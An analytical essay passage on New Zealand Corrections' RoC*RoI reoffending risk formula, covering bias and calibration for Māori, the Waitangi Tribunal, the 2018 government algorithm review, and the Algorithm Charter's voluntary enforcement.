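Their own study tested DRAOR, the probation officers' tool. Of its 19 items, 15 worked the same way for Māori and Europeans, and the tool ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups. But in a smaller sample of 372 people followed for a fixed period, Māori had higher predicted reoffending rates than Europeans at every score.

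RoC*RoI might be better calibrated for Māori than DRAOR. It is based on a person's criminal history, most of which DRAOR leaves out, so it may already account for much of the difference in reconviction rates. But any improvement would come partly from including whatever unequal policing added to Māori criminal records.

A newer study, *Psychometric Properties of the LS/CMI Among Men Under Correctional Supervision* (2026), tested a Canadian-designed inventory of risks and needs on 772 men managed by Corrections. Over one year, it found no significant difference between Māori and Europeans in how well the tool ranked people or in reoffending rates within each risk category. A sample of that size could miss a moderate difference, and neither study tested RoC*RoI.

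Courts in Australia and Canada have considered who should have to produce such evidence. Coulter and colleagues describe a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court of Western Australia gave little weight to the Static-99, a test for sexual reoffending, because nobody had validated it for Indigenous Australians. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held that the federal prison service had breached its duty to check its tools for Indigenous people, although using them was not unreasonable. RoC*RoI is less open to this objection because its developers built it on New Zealand records that included many Māori. But the Canadian ruling made the government responsible for checking, whereas Hemopo's claim against RoC*RoI failed because the evidence did not establish harm.

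Some criticisms would apply even to a perfectly calibrated RoC*RoI. Coulter and colleagues cite Armon Tamatea, who argued in 2017 that current best practice in correctional assessment fits poorly with Indigenous worldviews and called on researchers to re-examine it. Gordon and Webb argue that treating a vulnerable group as a future risk to others helps justify state intervention in its members' lives, and that risk policies harm Indigenous people.

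The argument for keeping a formula is that the alternative may be worse. Coulter and colleagues point out that researchers can test a fixed set of criteria for bias and correct it, which is very difficult when each officer relies on private judgement. I would give this argument no weight until someone tests the formula for bias.

### Why equal calibration can mean unequal errors

A score can predict equally well for two groups and still have a higher false positive rate in one of them. The false positive rate is the share of people rated high risk among those who did not return to prison. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 people, in which everyone scores either 0.7 or 0.2 and both scores are perfectly calibrated.

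| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.7 | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, returned to prison | 350 | 140 |
| Of these, did not return | 150 | 60 |
| People who score 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, returned to prison | 100 | 160 |
| Of these, did not return | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 150/550 = 27% | 60/700 = 9% |
| Share of those returning who were rated low | 100/450 = 22% | 160/300 = 53% |

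A score of 0.7 means the same risk in both groups, but among people who stay out of prison, those in Group A are about three times as likely as those in Group B to have been rated high risk. This happens because more people in Group A have high scores, and 30% of people with a score of 0.7 do not return to prison. To bring Group A's rate down to Group B's, Corrections would have to stop treating about 343 of Group A's 500 high scorers as high risk, while still treating everyone in Group B with the same score as high risk.

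Coulter and colleagues note that no tool can equalise both calibration and classification errors across groups that reoffend at different rates. The only exception is a tool that predicts perfectly. In New Zealand, reconviction within two years of leaving prison was on average 11.4% higher for Māori than for Europeans between 2010 and 2020. So if RoC*RoI is well calibrated for both groups, it is likely to rate Māori who would stay out of prison as high risk more often than Europeans who would also stay out.

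How much harm this does depends on the decision, because a high score can delay parole but help a prisoner get a place on a programme. For programme places, a false low rating can be the more harmful error, and in the example it is far more common in Group B. The same scores could therefore disadvantage Māori at parole while giving them better access to treatment. No one can judge the overall effect unless Corrections publishes both error rates by ethnicity and what followed from each rating.

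### The Tribunal's current inquiry

Hemopo later brought a separate claim about Māori reoffending rates, and in 2017 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty. The Tribunal recommended that Corrections commit to a target for reducing Māori reoffending and report regularly on its progress. This claim concerned Corrections' wider strategy, and its outcome did not overturn the 2005 finding on RoC*RoI.

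The Waitangi Tribunal is now conducting a much broader inquiry into the justice system, Wai 3060. It held three hearings on a preliminary part of the inquiry in 2022 and reported on that part in February 2023. As of May 2026, the Tribunal's *Reports by Wai number* listed no other Wai 3060 report. The Tribunal has invited people in prison to make claims and give evidence, and in June 2025 the inquiry's presiding officer issued directions on how they could take part. Prisoners could therefore describe first-hand how risk ratings affected their access to programmes and parole, which would help with the questions that the 2005 case left open.

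## How did the 2018 algorithm review and the Algorithm Charter treat the score?

In 2018 the Minister of Statistics and the Minister for Government Digital Services commissioned a review of the algorithms government agencies were using. The Government Chief Data Steward and the Government Chief Digital Officer carried it out. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, published the resulting *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) that October. The report covers 14 agencies, including Corrections, the police and Stats NZ itself.

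Each agency answered a standard set of questions in June and July 2018. The review focused on operational algorithms, meaning analytical processes that make or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. Stats NZ compared the answers with six principles that the Chief Data Steward and the Privacy Commissioner had issued in May. These included keeping human oversight and understanding a tool's limitations. The report summarises what agencies said about themselves, so its account of RoC*RoI depends heavily on Corrections' answers.

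### The case study

RoC*RoI is one of eight case studies in the report. It was meant to address reimprisonment, since 49% of released prisoners were back in prison within five years, which cost taxpayers about $650 million over that time. The formula used around 30 variables, not including ethnicity. Staff considered the score together with the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists.

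Stats NZ cited research in which even simple risk scales "invariably outperform" trained experts. If that is right, an expert who departs from the score will usually make the prediction worse, so expert opinion is an odd safeguard. It can still help when an expert knows something the formula does not include, such as an injury that stops a burglar from climbing. But the case study does not report how often staff who depart from the score are right.

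The RoC*RoI case study is the only one of the eight that doesn't end with an outcome. The one on school buses, for example, reports that an algorithm cut the time needed to review a route from up to four weeks to four hours. The RoC*RoI case study reports that about half of released prisoners return to prison, but not how accurately the score predicts which ones will. It also starts the five-year period at the date of the assessment, whereas Johnston starts it at release for prisoners. For someone assessed at the start of a six-year sentence, the two periods might not overlap.

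### Differences from Corrections' submission

Corrections' submission, published on data.govt.nz, contains several facts that are missing from the case study.

| Subject | Corrections' submission | Published case study |
|---|---|---|
| Legal challenges | People had challenged scores, particularly in parole cases, without judicial criticism of the method | Not mentioned |
| Scores above 0.7 | Lead to a high-risk designation and an expectation of intensive rehabilitation | Not mentioned |
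| Waitangi Tribunal | Made no adverse finding on the tool except for the failure to consult Māori | Not mentioned |
| Origin | Developed in 1995 | Not mentioned |
| Professional judgement | Staff can override a score and change the risk band | Staff consider scores together with professional opinions |

One of the review's main conclusions, as Stats NZ reported it, was that none of the agencies' material referred to the views of the people affected when describing how they developed their algorithms. Corrections' submission contained an example of this problem, since it acknowledged the Tribunal's criticism that the department had failed to consult Māori. Stats NZ's report does not mention the example.

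The two documents also give different impressions of how much Corrections relied on the score. Stats NZ put Corrections among the agencies that used algorithms "less extensively", to support staff in specific circumstances. Corrections wrote that it calculated a score for everyone under its management and that the tool was "critically important" to its operations. Stats NZ's figures imply about 45,000 new prison and community sentences a year. The phrase "less extensively" is fair if it refers to the number of algorithms, because Corrections listed only one.

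Even that count is uncertain. Johnston's 2021 list of Corrections' assessments includes the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale. If Corrections was already using it in 2018, the scale also seems to fit the review's definition of an operational algorithm.

In its questionnaire answer about safeguards, Corrections described practice frameworks for staff and their ability to override the score using professional judgement. Neither safeguard tests whether the formula is accurate, because both concern how staff use the score. The Accident Compensation Corporation, the public injury insurer, said it compared one of its models with real outcomes every year. Corrections also saw no need for more cross-government guidance or for access to independent experts, while almost all the agencies wanted both.

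When asked whether further algorithm development was likely to matter, Corrections said it had no current plans. Johnston later wrote that the recalibration was under way during the review, and the external report on the new model is dated 2018. Both accounts can be true if Corrections took "development" to mean building a new tool. But Corrections did not mention the recalibration, or the loss of accuracy that prompted it, in its submission, so readers of the published review could not tell that the score had been overestimating risk for people on community sentences.

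### Early criticism

Emily Keddell, a senior lecturer in social work at the University of Otago, criticised the lack of consultation soon after the report came out. She told MacManus, in *How Government algorithms are judging you*, that it was easy to avoid consulting people in the criminal justice system about RoC*RoI because they were among the most marginalised in society and others could easily dismiss their views. She also said it was unclear whether they were even told staff had used the tool.

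When discussing a police algorithm for family violence, Keddell objected more broadly that it might breach human rights to make legal judgements about people because they resemble others statistically. This objection is harder to sustain, since a psychologist who predicts reoffending from experience also compares a person with others. Her point about consultation does not depend on it, because a prisoner who does not know his score cannot point out a mistake in it, however the prediction was made.

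Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller analysis in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, a study funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation. They used RoC*RoI to show that government prediction was not new and listed the score's input variables in an appendix. They preferred the term "predictive models" to "artificial intelligence" because it covers older statistical formulas as well as newer systems. Like a neural network, a logistic regression learns its weights from past cases and can raise similar problems of bias and accountability.

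Gavaghan and colleagues wanted independent, public oversight of the accuracy of government models, but wrote that the necessary information was not yet readily available. They warned that having a person make the final decision is not a sufficient safeguard, because people may defer too readily to an algorithm. Promises of a "human in the loop" could then become "regulatory placebos". Relying on an algorithm also carries a legal risk, because an official body generally cannot hand over a power that Parliament has given it or bind itself in advance. On that reasoning, the Parole Board could lawfully consider a RoC*RoI score but could not treat 0.7 as an automatic bar to release.

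Gavaghan and colleagues did not think that individual legal challenges would be enough. People affected by a model often lack the knowledge or money to contest it, and no single case shows how the model works across a whole population. For instance, a prisoner might prove that his own score was wrong without learning anything about false positive rates for Māori. They therefore proposed an independent regulator that would issue guidance, keep a public register of government algorithms, report on them every year and monitor their effects.

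### From the review to the Charter

Several of Stats NZ's recommendations applied to RoC*RoI. Stats NZ said agencies should consider how to take account of the people an algorithm will affect, and how to build in a te ao Māori perspective (a Māori world view) through partnership under the Treaty. It also said they should explain clearly how algorithms inform significant decisions and consider publishing technical details, including computer code. Stats NZ saw opportunities for regular formal reviews to check for unintended effects.

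The recommendations on consultation concerned the development of algorithms. Although RoC*RoI had been in general use since 2001, Corrections was re-estimating its formula at the time, so it had an opportunity to apply the recommendations.

Stats NZ allowed for less openness in security and justice, where it said explaining an algorithm's influence on decisions might be better than publishing the algorithm. For RoC*RoI, more was public about the algorithm than about its influence. The Department of Corrections (2000) had published tables of the original models, and it later released the formula to Grainger. It was harder to find out how much a score changed a decision about parole or security classification.

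The government consulted on a draft charter, and data.govt.nz's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* briefed the minister on the submissions in February 2020. The final version appeared that July. *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, describes the charter as a key deliverable of New Zealand's 2018–2020 open government plan.

data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) cites the Otago study for its discussion of definitions, but the Charter did not create the regulator the study proposed. It has no fixed definition of an algorithm, though it expressly includes regression models, the family to which RoC*RoI belongs. Agencies rate each algorithm by how likely it is to cause unintended harm and how serious that harm would be, and concentrate on those with a high rating.

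RoC*RoI can affect how long people stay in prison, so the potential harm is serious. The likelihood of that harm is harder to rate without error rates by ethnicity. An agency that believes its tool is accurate for Māori could reasonably rate the likelihood as low, and an outsider who doubted this could not check without those rates. Johnston's article does not give a rating for RoC*RoI.

### Did Corrections sign?

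Corrections appears to have signed the Algorithm Charter when it launched. The launch announcement, in the Green Party's *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, names it among the first 21 signatories, and Scoop carried the same list. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* also lists it as a current signatory. However, Johnston wrote in February 2021 that Corrections was "currently preparing to sign".

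The launch list is better evidence of the date, because the government issued it to announce who had signed. Johnston may have worked from an earlier draft. His second principle refers to a Māori perspective in "algorithm development or procurement", whereas the final Charter refers to the development and use of algorithms. His third mentions engaging with groups that have an interest in algorithm development, but leaves out the final Charter's commitment to consult people affected by an algorithm's use. Both differences matter for RoC*RoI because Corrections developed it in the 1990s and still uses it.

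### Corrections' account of its compliance

Johnston explained how Corrections met or intended to meet each of six principles. On transparency, he said Corrections regularly answered information requests, trained staff to explain how risk data affected their recommendations and was preparing a journal article on the recalibration. These steps are useful, but information requests help only people who know what to ask. Wilson, in *Updated information regarding ROC*ROI algorithm and Seriousness of Offence Scores*, had to ask whether Corrections was still using the formula it had released to Grainger. Training staff to explain a score also doesn't require them to tell each person what it is, which was Keddell's concern.

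To address the te ao Māori perspective, Corrections cited three points: the score doesn't use ethnicity as a variable, it is accurate for Māori, and Corrections had invited Māori academics. The first two points concern statistical bias and don't show that Māori had any say in what the score should predict or which decisions it should affect. Gavaghan and colleagues also warn that leaving out a protected characteristic does not guarantee a fair result.

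The invitation to Māori academics came closer to what the Charter calls for. But Johnston did not say whether anyone had accepted, or whether the academics could change the model. He described their role as advising on risks and monitoring a revised tool whose modelling was already complete. Māori involvement at that stage would not remedy the lack of consultation that the Tribunal had criticised in 2005.

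Johnston's narrowest answer was on the principle of engaging with people. He said staff were talking to outsiders with an interest in algorithms, especially academics, and gave Otago's law school as an example. He did not mention prisoners, people on community sentences or their families. Academics can examine a formula, but they are less likely than those groups to know what happens when a prisoner with a score of 0.71 cannot get into the programme he is expected to complete.

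To ensure data quality, Corrections relied on rigorous checks in its own and other justice agencies' systems, and on tests of the model against actual reimprisonment. These checks can confirm that a conviction is recorded correctly, but they do not detect unequal policing. The Charter commits agencies to using suitable data and to identifying and managing this kind of bias.

A separate problem is that official data undercounted Māori in prison, according to a study described in RNZ's *Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori*. The undercount would not change anyone's RoC*RoI score, because the formula does not use ethnicity. But it could distort a comparison of the score's accuracy for Māori and other people if ethnicity records put some Māori in the wrong group.

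On privacy, ethics and human rights, Johnston cited the independent review of the recalibration, Corrections' work with public-sector groups on algorithm ethics, and people's right to challenge decisions in court. The independent review checked the model's statistics, but the Charter calls for regular peer reviews that look for unintended consequences, which would include delays in release and unequal errors. Court challenges do protect individuals, but they have the limits that Gavaghan and colleagues identified.

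Corrections cited the Parole Board's discretion and professional override as forms of human oversight, which both leave the final decision with people. The Charter also requires agencies to name a contact for public enquiries and to provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions informed by an algorithm. Johnston said research staff were available to answer enquiries, but did not describe a procedure for prisoners to request an override or appeal against a refusal.

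### Enforcement and later reviews

The consultancy Taylor Fry, in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), described the Charter as voluntary, with no sanctions and no formal monitoring of compliance. It interviewed Corrections and 13 other agencies, chosen as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. The findings do not single out Corrections, so they neither confirm nor contradict Johnston's account.

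Taylor Fry found almost universal support for the Charter and some progress. Many agencies had listed their algorithms and assessed the risks, but few had yet acted on specific commitments for specific algorithms. Many did not know how to put the commitment to Māori into practice, and public reporting was "fragmented and incomplete". Some agencies worried that the risk ratings were easy to manipulate because agencies rated themselves. Some also thought another agency had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm, which the review does not name.

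Experts told the reviewers that people had few ways to contest a decision informed by an algorithm, and that human overseers could become complacent. Taylor Fry suggested considering a public register and an oversight body. It rated both as important but hard to achieve, giving the oversight body the lowest possible score for ease.

According to johnielb in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, the government had completed two of the seven groups of improvements that Taylor Fry suggested. Officials had set up a forum for agencies to share their experience and, in December 2023, issued a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact. But no agency had published an assessment made with the toolkit. Canada requires federal agencies to publish their assessments.

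In December 2025 johnielb searched the websites of all the charter's signatories and found only one list of an agency's algorithms, on the Ministry of Justice's site. According to Taylor Fry's review on data.govt.nz, that list gives each algorithm's purpose, who uses the results and how risky the ministry considers it. A similar page for Corrections could be short, since the department reported only one operational algorithm in 2018. The Corrections website has a good deal of material on RoC*RoI, including the original models and Johnston's article, but neither gives the current weights.

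RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* describes a framework that includes a call to overhaul the Charter, with regular monitoring for bias and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. johnielb defends the Charter's emphasis on public trust and Māori interests, which Canada's rules largely lack, but would move its values into a broader data policy and its technical requirements into binding standards. Binding standards could help with RoC*RoI, because a duty to review the formula regularly is easier to enforce than a general promise to safeguard ethics.

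As of December 2025 the Charter was still voluntary, and the government had promised a central register of AI by 2027. Whether RoC*RoI appears on the register may depend on how officials define AI. The Charter covers regression models, but a register limited to newer systems could leave out RoC*RoI, which Corrections has used for more than twenty years.
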